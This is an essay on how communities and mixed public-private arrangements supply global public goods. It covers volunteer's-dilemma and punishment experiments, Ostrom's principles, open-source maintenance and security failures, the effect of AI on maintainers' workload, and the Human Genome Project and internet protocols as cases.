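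States accept equal votes and open publication most readily when the results have little military or commercial value and no member is far ahead. A state that already has most of the technology has less reason to join and more to lose by sharing. One such state joined Intelsat in return for a large share and a veto, which the other members accepted in exchange for early access and a later chance to renegotiate.

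## What community provision needs

A joint laboratory can set each member's contribution and refuse research time to countries that don't pay. A community of volunteers usually can't do either. Anyone may use Wikipedia or the Linux operating system without contributing, and nobody can make a volunteer work. In the ten-country game, such a community would produce nothing. Yet Wikipedia has millions of articles and Linux runs most of the world's web servers, so contributors must get something that the game leaves out.

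### Why people contribute

Open-source software is code that anyone may use, change and pass on. To explain why people write it, von Hippel and von Krogh (2009) combine two older models of innovation. In one, innovators fund their own work and earn the money back by controlling the result. In the other, they cooperate on a public good that the market fails to supply. Open-source programmers use their own resources to write code and then give it away, which makes sense if the work brings them benefits that free riders miss. For example, a programmer who fixes a bug gets a program that suits their own needs and learns how it works.

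Firms can have similar reasons. Suppose a firm needs a change to a shared program. If it keeps the change private, its programmers must fit it into every new version, which takes half a day each time. If they instead spend one day getting the change into the shared version, the project's maintainers, who review proposed changes and decide which to accept, will then keep it working. After three new versions, the firm has saved half a day by sharing the change. Its competitors benefit too, but that matters little if the firm makes its money from something else, such as computer chips.

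Much open-source work is part of somebody's job. Bergstrom, Garratt and Leo (2017), in *Let Me, or Let George?*, write that more than 12,000 programmers have contributed unpaid code to Linux. That probably overstates the role of volunteers. In its 2017 report on the development of the kernel, the core of the system, the Linux Foundation attributed only about 8 percent of recent changes to programmers it knew to be unpaid.

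Reputation is another motive. Open-source projects usually keep a public record of who wrote what, so a good contribution can help its author find work. But employers notice new features more easily than time spent checking other people's code, so reputation is probably a weaker motive for maintenance than for building features.

Some people also want to be the one who helps. Bergstrom and colleagues tested this with groups of two to eight people. All but one member of each group received $10. Any of these recipients could offer to give up a small sum, in which case the remaining member would receive $10 minus that sum. Only the first volunteer had to pay. Someone who cared only that somebody helped would wait until the last moment in case another member paid, while someone who wanted to do the good deed would volunteer at once.

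| Cost of helping | Volunteered at the first moment | Refused when nobody else could help |
|---|---|---|
| $1, anonymous | 22% | 21% |
| $1, with the helper named afterwards | 36% | 17% |
| $4, anonymous | 15% | 40% |
| $4, with the helper named afterwards | 19% | 42% |

Even if only 15 percent of people are this eager, a group of 30 people has a 99 percent chance of including at least one. The experiment's conclusion is that eager helpers can overcome free riding unless a good needs many people to contribute. But when the cost of helping rose from $1 to $4, about twice as many people refused, and many real contributions cost far more.

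### When one volunteer is enough

The volunteer's dilemma shows why the burden of acting matters more than the number of potential helpers. Suppose each member of a group gains 10 if at least one of them acts, and acting reduces a member's own payoff by 2. Acting is then worth 8, while waiting is worth 10 if someone else acts and 0 if nobody does. As in the vaccine example with two countries, acting and waiting are equally good in the equilibrium where everyone behaves alike, so the chance that all the others wait must be 0.2, whatever the group's size.

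More generally, let *b* be the benefit to each person, *c* the cost of acting and *n* the size of the group. Kopányi-Peuker (2018), in *Yes, I'll do it*, gives the formulas:

chance that each person acts = 1 − (c/b)^(1/(n − 1))

chance that nobody acts = (c/b)^(n/(n − 1))

| People in the group | Each person acts, at a cost of 2 | Nobody acts, at a cost of 2 | Nobody acts, at a cost of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
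| 2 | 80% | 4% | 64% |
| 10 | 16% | 17% | 78% |
| 100 | 1.6% | 19.7% | 79.8% |

A larger group is slightly more likely to fail, because each member relies more on the others. But the chance of failure never exceeds *c*/*b*, which is 20 percent for the cheap task and 80 percent for the expensive one. A community can therefore usually supply a best-shot good if one attempt costs little compared with the good's value to each member.

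Real groups produce a volunteer more often than the theory predicts. Kopányi-Peuker ran the game once with 648 people in Amsterdam and Valencia, with a benefit of €10 and a cost of €5 or €8. At a cost of €8, the theory gives a group of 15 only a 21 percent chance of having a volunteer, but all six such groups had at least one. Every larger group also had one, at either cost. Groups of three had a volunteer 67 percent of the time when volunteering cost €5 and 41 percent when it cost €8. *An Experimental Examination of the Volunteer's Dilemma* (Goeree, Holt and Smith, 2017) also found that larger groups went without a volunteer less often, contrary to the theory.

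This success involved duplicated contributions. In the group of 103, about 22 people each paid €5 for something that one of them could have supplied alone. The group still earned about 90 percent of the maximum possible, because all 103 people benefited. Software projects can reduce such duplication by publishing a list of open tasks and who is working on each.

Willing volunteers cannot provide a good if a single attempt takes more money or time than any one of them can give. Late-stage trials of a new drug, for example, can cost tens of millions of dollars. A thousand people who would each give an evening cannot run one unless somebody finds a way to divide the work into tasks short enough to finish in an evening.

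### Dividing a large task

In *Coase's Penguin, or, Linux and The Nature of the Firm* (Benkler, 2002), the legal scholar Yochai Benkler argued that three conditions, rather than a good's total cost, limit what volunteers can produce. The work must divide into parts that people can do separately, most parts must be small enough for someone with only a little time or interest, and combining the parts must take little effort or money.

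One of Benkler's examples is a NASA project that asked the public to mark craters on images of Mars. Each image took a few minutes. More than 85,000 people took part in the first six months and made about 1.9 million entries. A computer combined different people's marks on the same image, so a careless volunteer did little harm, and the result was nearly as good as an experienced geologist's.

The time needed for integration can by itself determine whether splitting up a job is worthwhile. Suppose a community splits a 1,000-hour job into 500 tasks of two hours each. If somebody needs 15 minutes to check each result and fit it in, integration takes 125 hours. If each result takes three hours, integration takes 1,500 hours, which is longer than one person would need to do the whole job alone. ITER's members ran into the same problem when they divided up the reactor.

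Contributors can work in parallel, but the people who integrate their work must know the whole project well enough to spot what a change might break. Adding contributors gives these people more to check without adding anyone qualified to help.

### Communication and punishment

Contributors can also become discouraged when others free ride. *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments* (Fehr and Gächter, 2000) cites a survey of 12 experiments in which players at first contributed 40 to 60 percent of their money on average, but 73 percent of players contributed nothing in the final round.

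Fehr and Gächter tested whether players would punish free riders at their own expense. The players, 112 students in Zurich, were in groups of four and each received 20 tokens per round. Each token a player contributed paid 0.4 tokens to every group member, including the contributor. In half of the rounds, players could then see what the others had contributed and assign them punishment points. Each point cut the target's earnings for the round by a tenth. Assigning a player one point cost the punisher one token, and assigning ten cost 30.

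Players could not build a reputation, because the screen showed the others' contributions in random order. If they all cared only about money, nobody would punish, so nobody would contribute.

| Average contribution, out of 20 tokens | All rounds, no punishment | All rounds, with punishment | Last round, no punishment | Last round, with punishment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same four players throughout | 7.5 | 17.0 | 3.2 | 18.2 |
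| New groups every round | 3.7 | 11.5 | 1.9 | 12.3 |

In the fixed groups, the option to punish raised contributions from 38 to 85 percent of what players had. Players in these groups who were punished for giving less than everything gave more in the next round 89 percent of the time. The cost of punishment left the groups poorer at first, but by the last round the fixed groups were earning about 20 percent more than they had without it, and the reshuffled groups about 10 percent more.

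Ostrom, Walker and Gardner (1992), in *Covenants with and without a Sword*, compared punishment with communication in a game about a common-pool resource. Each of eight players divided tokens between a safe investment and a shared pool that paid less per token as the group put more into it, so players cooperated by limiting what they put in the pool. The group earned most if it put in 36 tokens altogether, but self-interested players would put in 64.

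*Coping with Tragedies of the Commons* (Ostrom 1998) summarises this research. The figures below are for games in which each player had 25 tokens. They are shares of the largest possible return, so they are not comparable with the contribution rates in Zurich.

| What the players could do | Share of the maximum return | After paying for punishment |
|---|---|---|
| Neither talk nor punish | −3% | – |
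| Talk face to face before each round | 62% | – |
| Punish, but not talk | 39% | The gain disappeared |
| Talk once, then punish | 85% | 69% |
| Talk and adopt their own system of fines | 93% | 90% |

Players who talked had no way to enforce their promises, but they mostly kept them. They broke them 13 percent of the time in this version and 5 percent in an easier one with 10 tokens each. When someone broke a promise, the others scolded the offender without knowing who it was.

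The last row warrants some caution because only six groups had the chance to adopt their own fines, and all their members had played before. The four that adopted fines broke their agreements 4 percent of the time. The two that declined broke theirs 42 percent of the time and earned 56 percent of the maximum. Groups that could agree on fines may have been more cooperative to begin with.

*Integrative Experiments Identify How Punishment Impacts Welfare in Public Goods Games* (Alsobay, Rand and colleagues, 2025), a much larger study, supports the main result. It varied 14 features of the game across 360 conditions, with 7,100 participants. Punishment consistently raised contributions, but its effect on earnings ranged from a gain of 43 percent to a loss of 44 percent. The best single predictor of the effect on earnings was whether players could communicate. *Swords without covenants do not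 lead to self-governance* (Cason and Gangadharan, 2016) found that punishment didn't increase cooperation when costs and benefits were nonlinear, as they often are outside the laboratory.

Rules imposed from outside can work less well than letting people talk to each other. *Beyond Markets and States* (Ostrom, 2010) describes a Colombian field experiment in which people from five villages could discuss how much time to spend harvesting a forest. People from five other villages instead received a rule that set the best amount, with a one in 16 chance of inspection each round and a fine for exceeding the limit. The groups given the rule harvested more than those that had only talked. This is evidence against weakly enforced rules, and a regulator that inspected everyone might have done better.

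Members of software communities communicate a lot but can impose few penalties. They can reject a contributor's code or take away the right to change the program, but they can't penalize someone who only uses it. They usually don't need to, because software is non-rival.

### Ostrom's design principles

Villages and fishing communities have sometimes governed shared resources for centuries. In the 1980s, Elinor Ostrom and her colleagues screened more than 500 case studies to find out how. They recorded 27 rules about who could use a resource and 112 about how users could harvest it. Ostrom had hoped to identify the rules that led to success, but these varied too much from place to place. *Beyond Markets and States* instead lists broader principles that long-lived systems shared and failed ones lacked. The table shortens the paper's updated list and pairs each principle with common practice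 in open-source software.

| Principle | Example in an irrigation system | Counterpart in open-source software |
|---|---|---|
| Clear boundaries | Only certain farmers may draw water | Anyone may use the program, but few may approve changes |
| Rules that suit local conditions, with benefits in proportion to costs | Farmers who do more repairs get more water | Mostly absent, since heavy users may contribute nothing |
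| People affected can help change the rules | Farmers vote at meetings | Contributors have a say, but most users do not |
| Monitors who answer to the users | Farmers watch the canal and one another | Maintainers review changes in public |
| Penalties that start low and rise | A small fine, then a larger one | A rejected change, then a ban |
| Quick, cheap ways to settle disputes | A local meeting | Public discussion, or copying the code and starting a rival project |
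| Government respects the users' right to make rules | The state leaves the canal to the farmers | Courts enforce open-source licences |
| Layers of organisation for larger systems | Branch canals within a river system | Maintainers for each part of the Linux kernel |

The evidence for natural resources is good. The lecture cites a review of more than 100 studies, two-thirds of which confirmed that robust systems had most of these features and failed ones did not. Farmer-governed irrigation systems in Nepal produced more rice, shared water more evenly and were better maintained than government systems. Ostrom adds that farmers got higher yields with channels of mud, rock and timber than government agencies got with channels of concrete and iron.

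The principles need some adapting for software. Software cannot be overused, so it does not need the limits on use that an irrigation system does. Dissatisfied contributors can also copy the whole program while leaving the original intact, an option that no fishing village has.

However, maintainers have limited time. Anyone can send a bug report to an open project, and an hour spent on one report is not available for another. The software is a public good, but its maintainers' attention is a common-pool resource, like a fishery. The principles about boundaries, monitoring and rising penalties therefore apply to requests for that attention.

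The principle that benefits should be proportional to costs is harder to apply to open-source software. Farmers who neglect a canal will eventually lose their own water, and their neighbours know who they are. A bank may rely on an open-source library without knowing it, because the library came inside another product. The bank then has no reason to contribute until something breaks.

### The record of open-source software

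In *The Value of Open Source Software* (2024), Hoffmann, Nagle and Zhou estimated what the most widely used open-source programs are worth. Rewriting them once would cost about $4.15 billion. If each firm that uses a program had to write its own version, the total would be about $8.8 trillion, more than 2,000 times as much.

The second figure is best read as an upper bound, because without open-source software many firms would buy a shared commercial product or go without instead of writing their own. But the gap between the two figures still shows how much the world gains from code that thousands of firms can use at once.

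The study also found that about 5 percent of developers created 96 percent of the larger value. A community with thousands of listed contributors may therefore depend on a few people. Most projects also do not succeed. Schweik and English classified more than 100,000 projects on the hosting site SourceForge for their book *Internet Success* (2012) and found that contributors had abandoned a large share of them.

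Three well-known security failures show what happens when upkeep depends on too few people.

OpenSSL is a library that encrypts web traffic. In 2012, its developers released a version that failed to check the length of one type of message, which let attackers read passwords and secret keys from a server's memory. Researchers discovered the flaw, known as Heartbleed, only in 2014, when around half a million secure websites were vulnerable. OpenSSL had one full-time developer and had been receiving about $2,000 a year in donations.

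Thousands of firms had the skill to examine the code and a strong interest in doing so, but each could assume that another had already looked. This is a volunteer's dilemma, made harder because a missing review is much more difficult to notice than a missing feature. Having many users therefore does not guarantee many reviewers, despite the popular open-source saying that "given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow".

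Log4j is a library that Java programs use to keep records of what they do. In December 2021, its maintainers disclosed that an attacker could take over a computer by getting Log4j to record a certain line of text. A feature that contributors added in 2013 caused the problem. The maintainers, mostly volunteers with other jobs, released a first fix within weeks of learning about the flaw.

Writing the repair was a best-shot task because one good version was enough for everyone, and a small community could manage it. Every organisation using the software then had to install the repair, which was closer to a weakest-link task, and the maintainers had no power to make them do it. The US government's Cyber Safety Review Board expected vulnerable copies to remain in use for a decade or longer.

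Lasse Collin maintained XZ Utils, a set of tools for compressing files, essentially alone and unpaid. From 2021, someone using the name Jia Tan sent in useful changes. Other accounts, probably part of the same scheme, complained that Collin was too slow and urged him to share control. Collin explained that he had mental health problems and that the project was a hobby, and later made Jia Tan a maintainer.

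In early 2024, Jia Tan released versions of XZ Utils with a hidden back door that could have given its author access to many Linux machines. Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, found it by chance after noticing that logins were taking about half a second longer than usual. Most Linux distributions had not yet adopted the new versions.

This attack exploited the way communities build trust. Collin could see only useful work, and more than two years of it would have satisfied most projects. A second experienced reviewer might have caught the back door, but nobody else had been willing to do the job.

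In all these cases the community had produced a valuable program but lacked the labour to maintain it. People who add something to a program gain a tool they can use, new skills and a reputation. But the program needs maintenance for as long as anyone uses it, and users notice that work mainly when it fails. The most direct remedy is to pay maintainers, with public or private money.

### How AI changes the maintainers' load

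AI greatly reduces the work of writing a contribution, but not necessarily the work of reviewing it. Suppose 40 people each send a project one change a week, and each change takes a maintainer half an hour to review, for a total of 20 hours a week. If AI tools let the same people send ten changes each, the total rises to 200 hours a week unless the maintainers also get faster.

Daniel Stenberg, who leads curl, a data-transfer tool built into billions of devices, saw this happen with bug reports. Curl used to pay people who reported genuine security flaws. Stenberg reported that the share of submissions that were genuine fell from more than 15 percent to less than 5 percent in 2025, as people sent in plausible reports written by AI. If each report takes an hour to check, the time needed to find one real flaw rises from less than seven hours to more than twenty. Curl stopped paying rewards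 at the end of January 2026.

Better models have since changed the problem. In spring 2026, Stenberg described fewer worthless reports but a flood of good ones that took hours of work a day. Willy Tarreau, a Linux kernel developer, wrote that the kernel's security list had gone from two or three reports a week to between five and ten a day in about two years. Most were now correct, and the team had to bring in more maintainers. A correct report is valuable but creates more work than a false one, because somebody has to fix the flaw.

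In April 2026, the AI company Anthropic withheld its model Claude Mythos Preview from general release because of its hacking ability. Through Project Glasswing, it gave selected organisations, including the Linux Foundation, access to the model so that they could secure their software before attackers used such abilities against it. Anthropic also promised up to $100 million in free use of the model and $4 million in donations to open-source security groups.

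At the launch, Anthropic reported that maintainers had fully repaired fewer than 1 percent of the potential flaws the model had found. Although the count was early and responsible disclosure takes time, it suggests that finding flaws is no longer the slowest step. Epoch AI, a research group, reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) and found a real jump in the ability to exploit flaws, but an unclear practical gain in finding them. If attackers get similar models, maintainers will have less time to repair each flaw, even if the number of flaws stays the same.

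AI can write repairs as well. In the final of a US government competition in August 2025, automated systems found 54 flaws that the organisers had planted in open-source programs and repaired 43 of them. They also found 18 flaws that were already in the programs and supplied 11 repairs. Each task cost about $152 on average. Models have improved a lot since then, so the cost of writing a repair is unlikely to remain the main obstacle.

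A maintainer still has to decide whether a repair is right for the project and will not break something else. AI can help with that too, but the XZ attack is a reason to be cautious about accepting code that no trusted person has read. AI's effect on maintainers' workload probably depends on who does the checking. A contributor who confirms a flaw, tests a repair and submits both saves the maintainer work, while one who forwards a model's raw output leaves the checking to the maintainer.

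Communities have begun to set boundaries, in line with Ostrom's first principle. Gentoo, a version of Linux, banned AI-generated contributions in 2024. The Linux kernel allows AI assistance but requires a human to take responsibility for each change. A ban is simple, but it is hard to enforce and turns away useful work. Holding contributors responsible for what they submit seems the better rule, provided maintainers can identify repeat offenders and exclude them with little effort.

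### Conditions for community provision

A community is most likely to supply and maintain a global public good when:

- enough contributors gain something from the work itself, such as a tool they need, skills, reputation or wages;
- one attempt costs little compared with its value to each potential contributor, or the work divides into small, separate tasks;
- checking a contribution and fitting it in takes much less effort than making it;
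- one person's mistake or absence cannot ruin the whole;
- contributors can talk to one another and make their own rules, with penalties that start low and that they are willing to impose;
- anyone may use the good, but only people who have earned trust may change it, and no single person can approve a dangerous change;
- maintainers can limit demands on their time, including floods of AI-written code and reports;
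- somebody has a lasting reason, or regular pay, to do the upkeep that volunteers avoid;
- users can and do install repairs once the community has made them.

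## Mixed provision and the case for many centres of decision

Many global public goods are provided in more than one way at once. A government may pay to maintain software that volunteers wrote, or several funding agencies may set a goal that laboratories around the world then pursue. Supporters of polycentric systems, in which many independent centres make decisions at different levels, think such mixtures often work better than a single authority. Barrett accepts that local institutions can succeed but doubts that they are enough when a problem crosses borders.

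### The polycentric argument

The idea comes from studies of American cities. In the 1950s, many scholars thought metropolitan areas were chaotic because so many separate governments served them. Elinor Ostrom and her colleagues compared police departments and never found a large one that outperformed smaller ones in the same area at direct services to citizens. Ostrom (2010), in *Polycentric systems for coping with collective action and global environmental change*, sees a similar mistake in the belief that only a global authority can deal with climate change. Goodman (2024), in *The Polycentric Production of Global Public Goods*, extends the argument to goods such as peace and the prevention of nuclear war. It runs roughly as follows:

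1. Central provision suffers from poor knowledge, weak incentives, abuse of power and high bargaining costs.
2. Smaller units gain local benefits from acting, so many will act without waiting for a treaty.
3. Trials in many places teach everyone else what works, and regular contact builds trust.
4. Many centres can therefore supply a global good between them.

Barrett replies that such action is welcome but cannot replace agreement between states. Barrett (2016) describes the international system as very bad at enforcement and very good at coordination. He therefore shares Ostrom's doubts about waiting for an enforceable treaty on emission cuts, but would look for a better treaty.

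The comparison with cities is weak because American police departments work under state and national governments that can tax, pass laws and settle disputes. The 1961 article that introduced the term "polycentric" listed "central mechanisms to resolve conflicts" among the things that can make separate governments work as a system. The mechanisms for resolving conflicts between countries are far weaker.

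### Are central bodies worse suppliers?

The argument from local knowledge is persuasive for production. McGinnis (2011), in *Costs and Challenges of Polycentric Governance*, expects institutions to suit local conditions better when people who know those conditions choose them. A treaty body is unlikely to know which buildings in a town need insulation, but the town doesn't know how much the whole world must cut emissions. A treaty can set the total cut and leave the methods to its members, so a treaty body's poor local knowledge is not a reason to do without a treaty.

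Central bodies are also vulnerable to their strongest members. The United States has stopped the World Trade Organization's Appellate Body from working by blocking the appointment of new judges, according to *Governing Global Public Goods* (2026), a policy brief from Club de Madrid, a forum of former heads of government. If there are several centres and one stops working, the others can carry on. But smaller units can also abuse power. Ostrom warns of "local tyrants" and relies on larger units to restrain them.

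Having many centres of decision reduces bargaining only when each can do useful work without the consent of the rest. Negotiations among nearly 200 states are slow, and *From multilateral organizations to transactions* (2025) challenges the assumption that multilateral organisations are generally an efficient way to provide global public goods. But if every pair among 200 parties needed a separate deal, there would be 19,900 deals to negotiate.

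### How far local benefits go

Cutting emissions often has local benefits. Insulation lowers heating bills, and people who cycle to work may become healthier. In a trial at Oberlin College in Ohio, feedback, education and incentives reduced electricity use in dormitories by 32 percent. By 2010, more than 1,000 American mayors had pledged to cut emissions to at least 5 percent below 1990 levels.

The ten-country game shows how much local benefits can achieve. A contribution costs 1 and returns 0.3 to every country, so the contributor loses 0.7. Suppose each country can make ten cuts at that cost, and the cuts also bring local benefits of different sizes.

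| Cuts available to each country | Local benefit of each | Country's own gain from each | World's gain from each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 2.9 |
| 3 | 0.5 | −0.2 | 2.5 |
| 4 | 0.1 | −0.6 | 2.1 |

A self-interested country makes only three of the ten cuts that would benefit the world. Smaller units may do even less. A city with a tenth of its country's people gets only 0.03 of the global benefit from a cut. Even if it also receives the whole local benefit of 0.9, it loses 0.07, because the cut costs 1. The polycentric argument therefore works best when local benefits cover nearly the entire cost.

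Ostrom acknowledges that leakage, the movement of production to places with looser rules, can also cancel some of the benefit. *Coordination vs. Voluntarism and Enforcement in Sustaining International Environmental Cooperation* (2021), from Ruhr University Bochum, sets out Barrett's model, in which leakage reduces the value of a contribution by the share that moves. If two-thirds of the cut leaks, a contribution worth 3 to the world is worth only 1, which is no more than it costs. An agreement that covers all the places where production could move prevents this.

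Ostrom's evidence that local efforts were together reducing emissions was weak. She credited the European Union's emissions trading scheme with a substantial reduction, citing a 2 percent fall in emissions between 1990 and 2005, but the scheme only began in 2005. Mayors' pledges were also weak evidence because they were not yet actual cuts. Future Earth's *Can bottom-up climate action save the day?* notes that many initiatives by cities, firms and other non-state groups do no monitoring, and that some quietly disappear after states withdraw support.

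Uncoordinated action can still make a large difference. MIT's *Can the world meet global climate targets without coordinated global action?* models an energy transition in which warming levels off at 2.8°C by 2150. That is 2.5°C less than in a widely used business-as-usual projection, but well above the Paris Agreement's goal.

### What trials and trust add

Cole (2022), in *Advantages of a Polycentric Approach to Climate Change Policy*, argues that the two main advantages of many centres of decision are more chances to experiment and more contact through which the parties can build trust. The case for experimentation is stronger, because if one city finds a cheaper way to heat buildings, every other city can copy it.

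But cheaper methods do not necessarily make treaties more effective. According to Ruhr University Bochum's slides, a treaty without outside penalties attracts just enough members for their number to exceed the cost of contributing divided by the benefit each contribution brings to each country. At a cost of 1 and a benefit of 0.3, the treaty attracts four members and the world gains 8. If trials halve the cost, it attracts only two members and the world gains only 5, because two countries now benefit from contributing even if the others don't.

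Trade restrictions reverse this result. In the earlier example, a country joined once seven others were members. If the cost is halved, joining leaves a country 0.2 worse off before trade is counted, so it joins once six others are members. All ten then join, and the world gains 25. If the cost falls below 0.3, every country contributes even without a treaty. Barrett's preferred agreements and Ostrom's experiments can therefore reinforce each other.

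The lessons from a trial are themselves a public good. A town that pays for a trial gets only a small part of the benefit others draw from it, so towns will run too few trials without outside money. They also have to measure the results, or others will have little to copy.

Trust is harder to build between states than between villagers. Inside Climate News' *Why the Paris Climate Agreement Might be Doomed to Fail* reports an experiment by Barrett and Dannenberg in which players made pledges and could name and shame one another. Most contributed less than they had promised, and hardly more than players without that option. Talking worked much better in Ostrom's laboratory games, but her players didn't have to reach an uncertain threshold to avoid a catastrophe.

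Theoretical models give some support to having many centres of decision. In *Coalition-structured governance improves cooperation to provide public goods*, players in overlapping coalitions cooperate more than players in a single coalition. The single coalition has no enforcement, so the result doesn't show that overlapping groups do better than a treaty with penalties. *Governing the Global Commons with Local Institutions* (Bodnar and Salathé, 2012) models institutions that can punish free riders only nearby, and finds that the institutions' reach strongly affects whether they can maintain a larger commons.

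### Where each side is right

Ostrom called an international treaty a vital but missing step, so she and Barrett disagree less about whether states should cooperate than about how much other actors can do before a treaty exists. How much those actors can do depends on the aggregation rule.

| Rule | What many centres can do by themselves | What needs agreement between states |
|---|---|---|
| Summation | Contributions that pay for themselves locally | Contributions that cost the giver more than it gets back |
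| Weighted sum | Cuts by heavily weighted contributors that suffer most of their own pollution | Cuts by those whose pollution mostly harms others |
| Threshold | Reaching a small, known minimum | Large sums, or an uncertain minimum |
| Weakest link | Carrying out the work in each place | Getting everyone to act and paying for those that cannot |
| Best shot | Cheap attempts in many places | Attempts too expensive for any one centre |

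An agreement between countries doesn't always require enforcement. In Barrett's simplified model of smallpox, a country might get 5 if it lets the disease persist, 3 if it eliminates it while others don't, and 7 if every country eliminates it. A country that acts alone loses 2, but once all the others have acted, it gains 2 by joining them. Local vaccinators can do the work, while an international body assures each country that the others will finish theirs.

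Keohane (2016) takes a position between the two, arguing that decentralised coordination will not solve climate change but could lead to deeper cooperation. That seems right for goods whose costs fall with experience, but it is less reassuring for a weakest-link good, where one centre that never joins can undo the work of the others.

### The Human Genome Project

The Human Genome Project began in 1990 to sequence the roughly three billion chemical letters, or bases, in human DNA. Two US government agencies, the National Institutes of Health and the Department of Energy, planned to spend about $3 billion over 15 years. The Wellcome Trust, a British medical charity, also became a major funder. A few funders that badly wanted the result could together pay for most of the project, which began without a treaty.

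The funders of the Human Genome Project set the goal, and 20 sequencing centres in six countries did the work. The work could be divided this way because each centre could sequence its own stretch of DNA and the results could then be combined. The centres also agreed on a standard of accuracy so that one careless laboratory would not spoil the shared result.

The laboratories faced a free-rider problem even though they were already being paid to contribute. The main temptation was to delay releasing data, because a laboratory that did so could search its own sequence for important genes first while still reading what everyone else had published. If all of them had done this, the public database would have grown slowly and laboratories might have repeated one another's work.

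In February 1996, funders and leading scientists met in Bermuda and agreed on rules to prevent it. Laboratories were to release any assembled stretch longer than 1,000 bases, preferably within 24 hours, and to put finished sequence into public databases immediately. Scientists usually wait to release data until they publish a paper. American and British funders made early release a condition of support, so laboratories that broke the rules risked losing their funding, a penalty that a purely voluntary community would have lacked.

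Competition also sped up the public project. In 1998 a new company, Celera, announced it would sequence the genome in three years and sell access to its data. Both groups announced drafts in June 2000, and the public project finished in 2003, two years ahead of its original schedule.

Celera's restrictions provided an unusual test of open release. Some genes appeared first in Celera's database, and companies had to pay to use them until the public project sequenced them too. *Intellectual Property Rights and Innovation*, a 2013 study by the economist Heidi Williams, compared these genes with others and found that Celera's restrictions reduced later research and product development by about 20 to 30 percent. This is good evidence that access rules affect how much the world benefits from a discovery, but it doesn't show that private sequencing was harmful overall, since Celera may have made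 some genes available sooner.

Coral's *We Need a Human Genome Project for Artificial Intelligence* proposes the Human Genome Project as a model for AI. Anyone who copies it would need to check whether their own project has the same advantages, above all a clear endpoint and work that laboratories can complete separately.

### Internet protocols

The US Defense Department's research agency, ARPA, funded an early computer network and the design of TCP/IP, the internet's basic protocols (shared rules that let different computers exchange data). It told everyone on its network to switch to TCP/IP on 1 January 1983. It also paid for a version that the University of California, Berkeley, distributed with its operating system, which made the protocols easy for other institutions to adopt.

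Engineers then took over most of the standard-setting. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) began in 1986 with a meeting of 21 researchers, all funded by the US government, and soon opened to everyone. It has no formal membership. Participants propose standards, test them in working software and look for "rough consensus" instead of voting. The standards are free to read and use, and adopting them is voluntary.

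Voluntary adoption works because a protocol becomes more useful as more people use it. Once most networks had chosen TCP/IP, the rest had their own reasons to follow. Governments had backed a rival set of protocols from the International Organization for Standardization, and from 1990 the US government required its agencies to buy products that supported them. But TCP/IP products were already available and worked, so many agencies kept using them, and the government dropped the requirement in 1995.

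This case supports the polycentric claim about knowledge, since engineers who ran networks judged the technology better than the officials who wrote the purchasing rule. It doesn't show that the community could have managed without the state, because public money had paid for the winning design and its first users.

The IETF has had much more trouble replacing a standard. The older version of the Internet Protocol allows only about 4.3 billion addresses. In 1995 the IETF published a successor with vastly more, but the two versions cannot communicate directly, so early adopters still had to support the old one. Three decades later, only around half of Google's users connect with the new version. The IETF cannot pay networks to switch or penalise those that wait.

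States may also want more control over a system that has worked largely without them. Shackelford (2016) warns in *On Climate Change and Cyber Attacks* that many states are asserting greater authority online, which could fragment governance as insecurity grows.

### How public support can help communities

Public money can pay for upkeep that volunteers avoid. In 2022, Germany's government set up the Sovereign Tech Fund, now part of the Sovereign Tech Agency. The agency pays maintainers and other developers to repair, test and secure open-source software that many other programs rely on. By late 2024 it had committed more than €23 million to about 60 projects, including curl and Log4j.

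The communities still decide what goes into their programs, and anyone may use the improvements. Germany pays for a good that helps the whole world, but its own firms and public services depend on the same software. The sums are small compared with the $4.15 billion that Hoffmann and colleagues estimated it would cost to rewrite the most widely used open-source programs once. It is hard to tell how much the funding helps, because successful maintenance often means that nothing goes wrong.

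Free computing time helps when the cost of a single attempt deters volunteers. In the volunteer's dilemma, everyone benefits if at least one person acts. If ten people would each gain 10 and acting costs 8, nobody acts 78 percent of the time. If a public body covers 6 of the 8, that falls to 17 percent. In March 2020, US government laboratories, universities and companies began offering free supercomputer time for COVID-19 research, and reviewers matched proposals to suitable machines. Some publicly funded open AI models rely on similar support.

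Governments can also help as customers. In 2012, France asked its ministries to give more weight to open-source software when buying technology. Frank Nagle estimated in *Government Technology Policy, Social Value, and National Competitiveness* (2019) that this led to nearly 600,000 additional open-source contributions a year from France. The failed American rule on network protocols suggests that procurement works better when it strengthens a technology that people already find useful.

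### How public support can do harm

Government money may replace private contributions instead of adding to them, which economists call crowding out. *Is Crowding Out Due Entirely to Fundraising?* (Andreoni and Payne, 2011), a study of more than 8,000 American charities, found that a $1 grant reduced private donations by about 75 cents, mainly because charities put less effort into raising money. Software communities may respond differently, since many contributors give time and need the program themselves. Still, a funder could ask large corporate users to match its payments so that they don't withdraw their own support.

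Payment can also upset people who continue to work for free. In 2006, supporters of Debian, a volunteer-run version of Linux, raised money to pay two release managers so the next version would come out on time. Some unpaid developers objected and cut back their work. The version appeared in April 2007, about four months late, though Debian had missed release dates before, so the payments may not have caused the delay.

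Capture is a more serious danger when a public body helps write the rules. In 2006, the US standards agency NIST approved a method of generating random numbers for encryption that the National Security Agency (NSA) had promoted. The following year, cryptographers pointed out that whoever had chosen certain of its constants might be able to predict its output. Documents that Edward Snowden leaked in 2013 indicated that the NSA had worked to weaken encryption standards. NIST then advised against using the method and withdrew it in 2014. Outside experts had identified the danger early through open review, but they had no power to remove the standard.

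Even an honest funder can limit a community's independence. In October 2025, the Python Software Foundation, which supports a widely used programming language, turned down a $1.5 million US government grant for security work. The terms would have barred it from running diversity programmes, even with money from other sources, and could have let the government reclaim grant money already paid.

Dependence on one funder also makes a service fragile. In April 2025, the US government contract that funds the international catalogue of known software flaws was within a day of expiring when officials extended it for 11 months. Several funders would reduce this risk, but each might wait for the others to pay.

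### A division of labour

Club de Madrid recommends that global institutions set common norms and coordinate, that regional and task-based coalitions carry out much of the work, and that delivery stay close to the people it serves. The technological cases suggest dividing the work by task as well as by geographical level.

| Task | Human Genome Project | Internet protocols | Upkeep of open-source software |
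|---|---|---|---|
| **Setting goals** | Public funders and a charity, with leading scientists | ARPA at first, then an open community of engineers | Maintainers, with funders choosing which work to support |
| **Paying** | Mostly the same funders | The US government at first, then mainly participants' employers | Firms, donors and some governments |
| **Producing** | Laboratories in six countries | Engineers and network operators | Maintainers and other contributors |
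| **Enforcing** | Funders, through conditions on grants | Nobody, except that incompatible networks lose connections | Maintainers, by rejecting changes |

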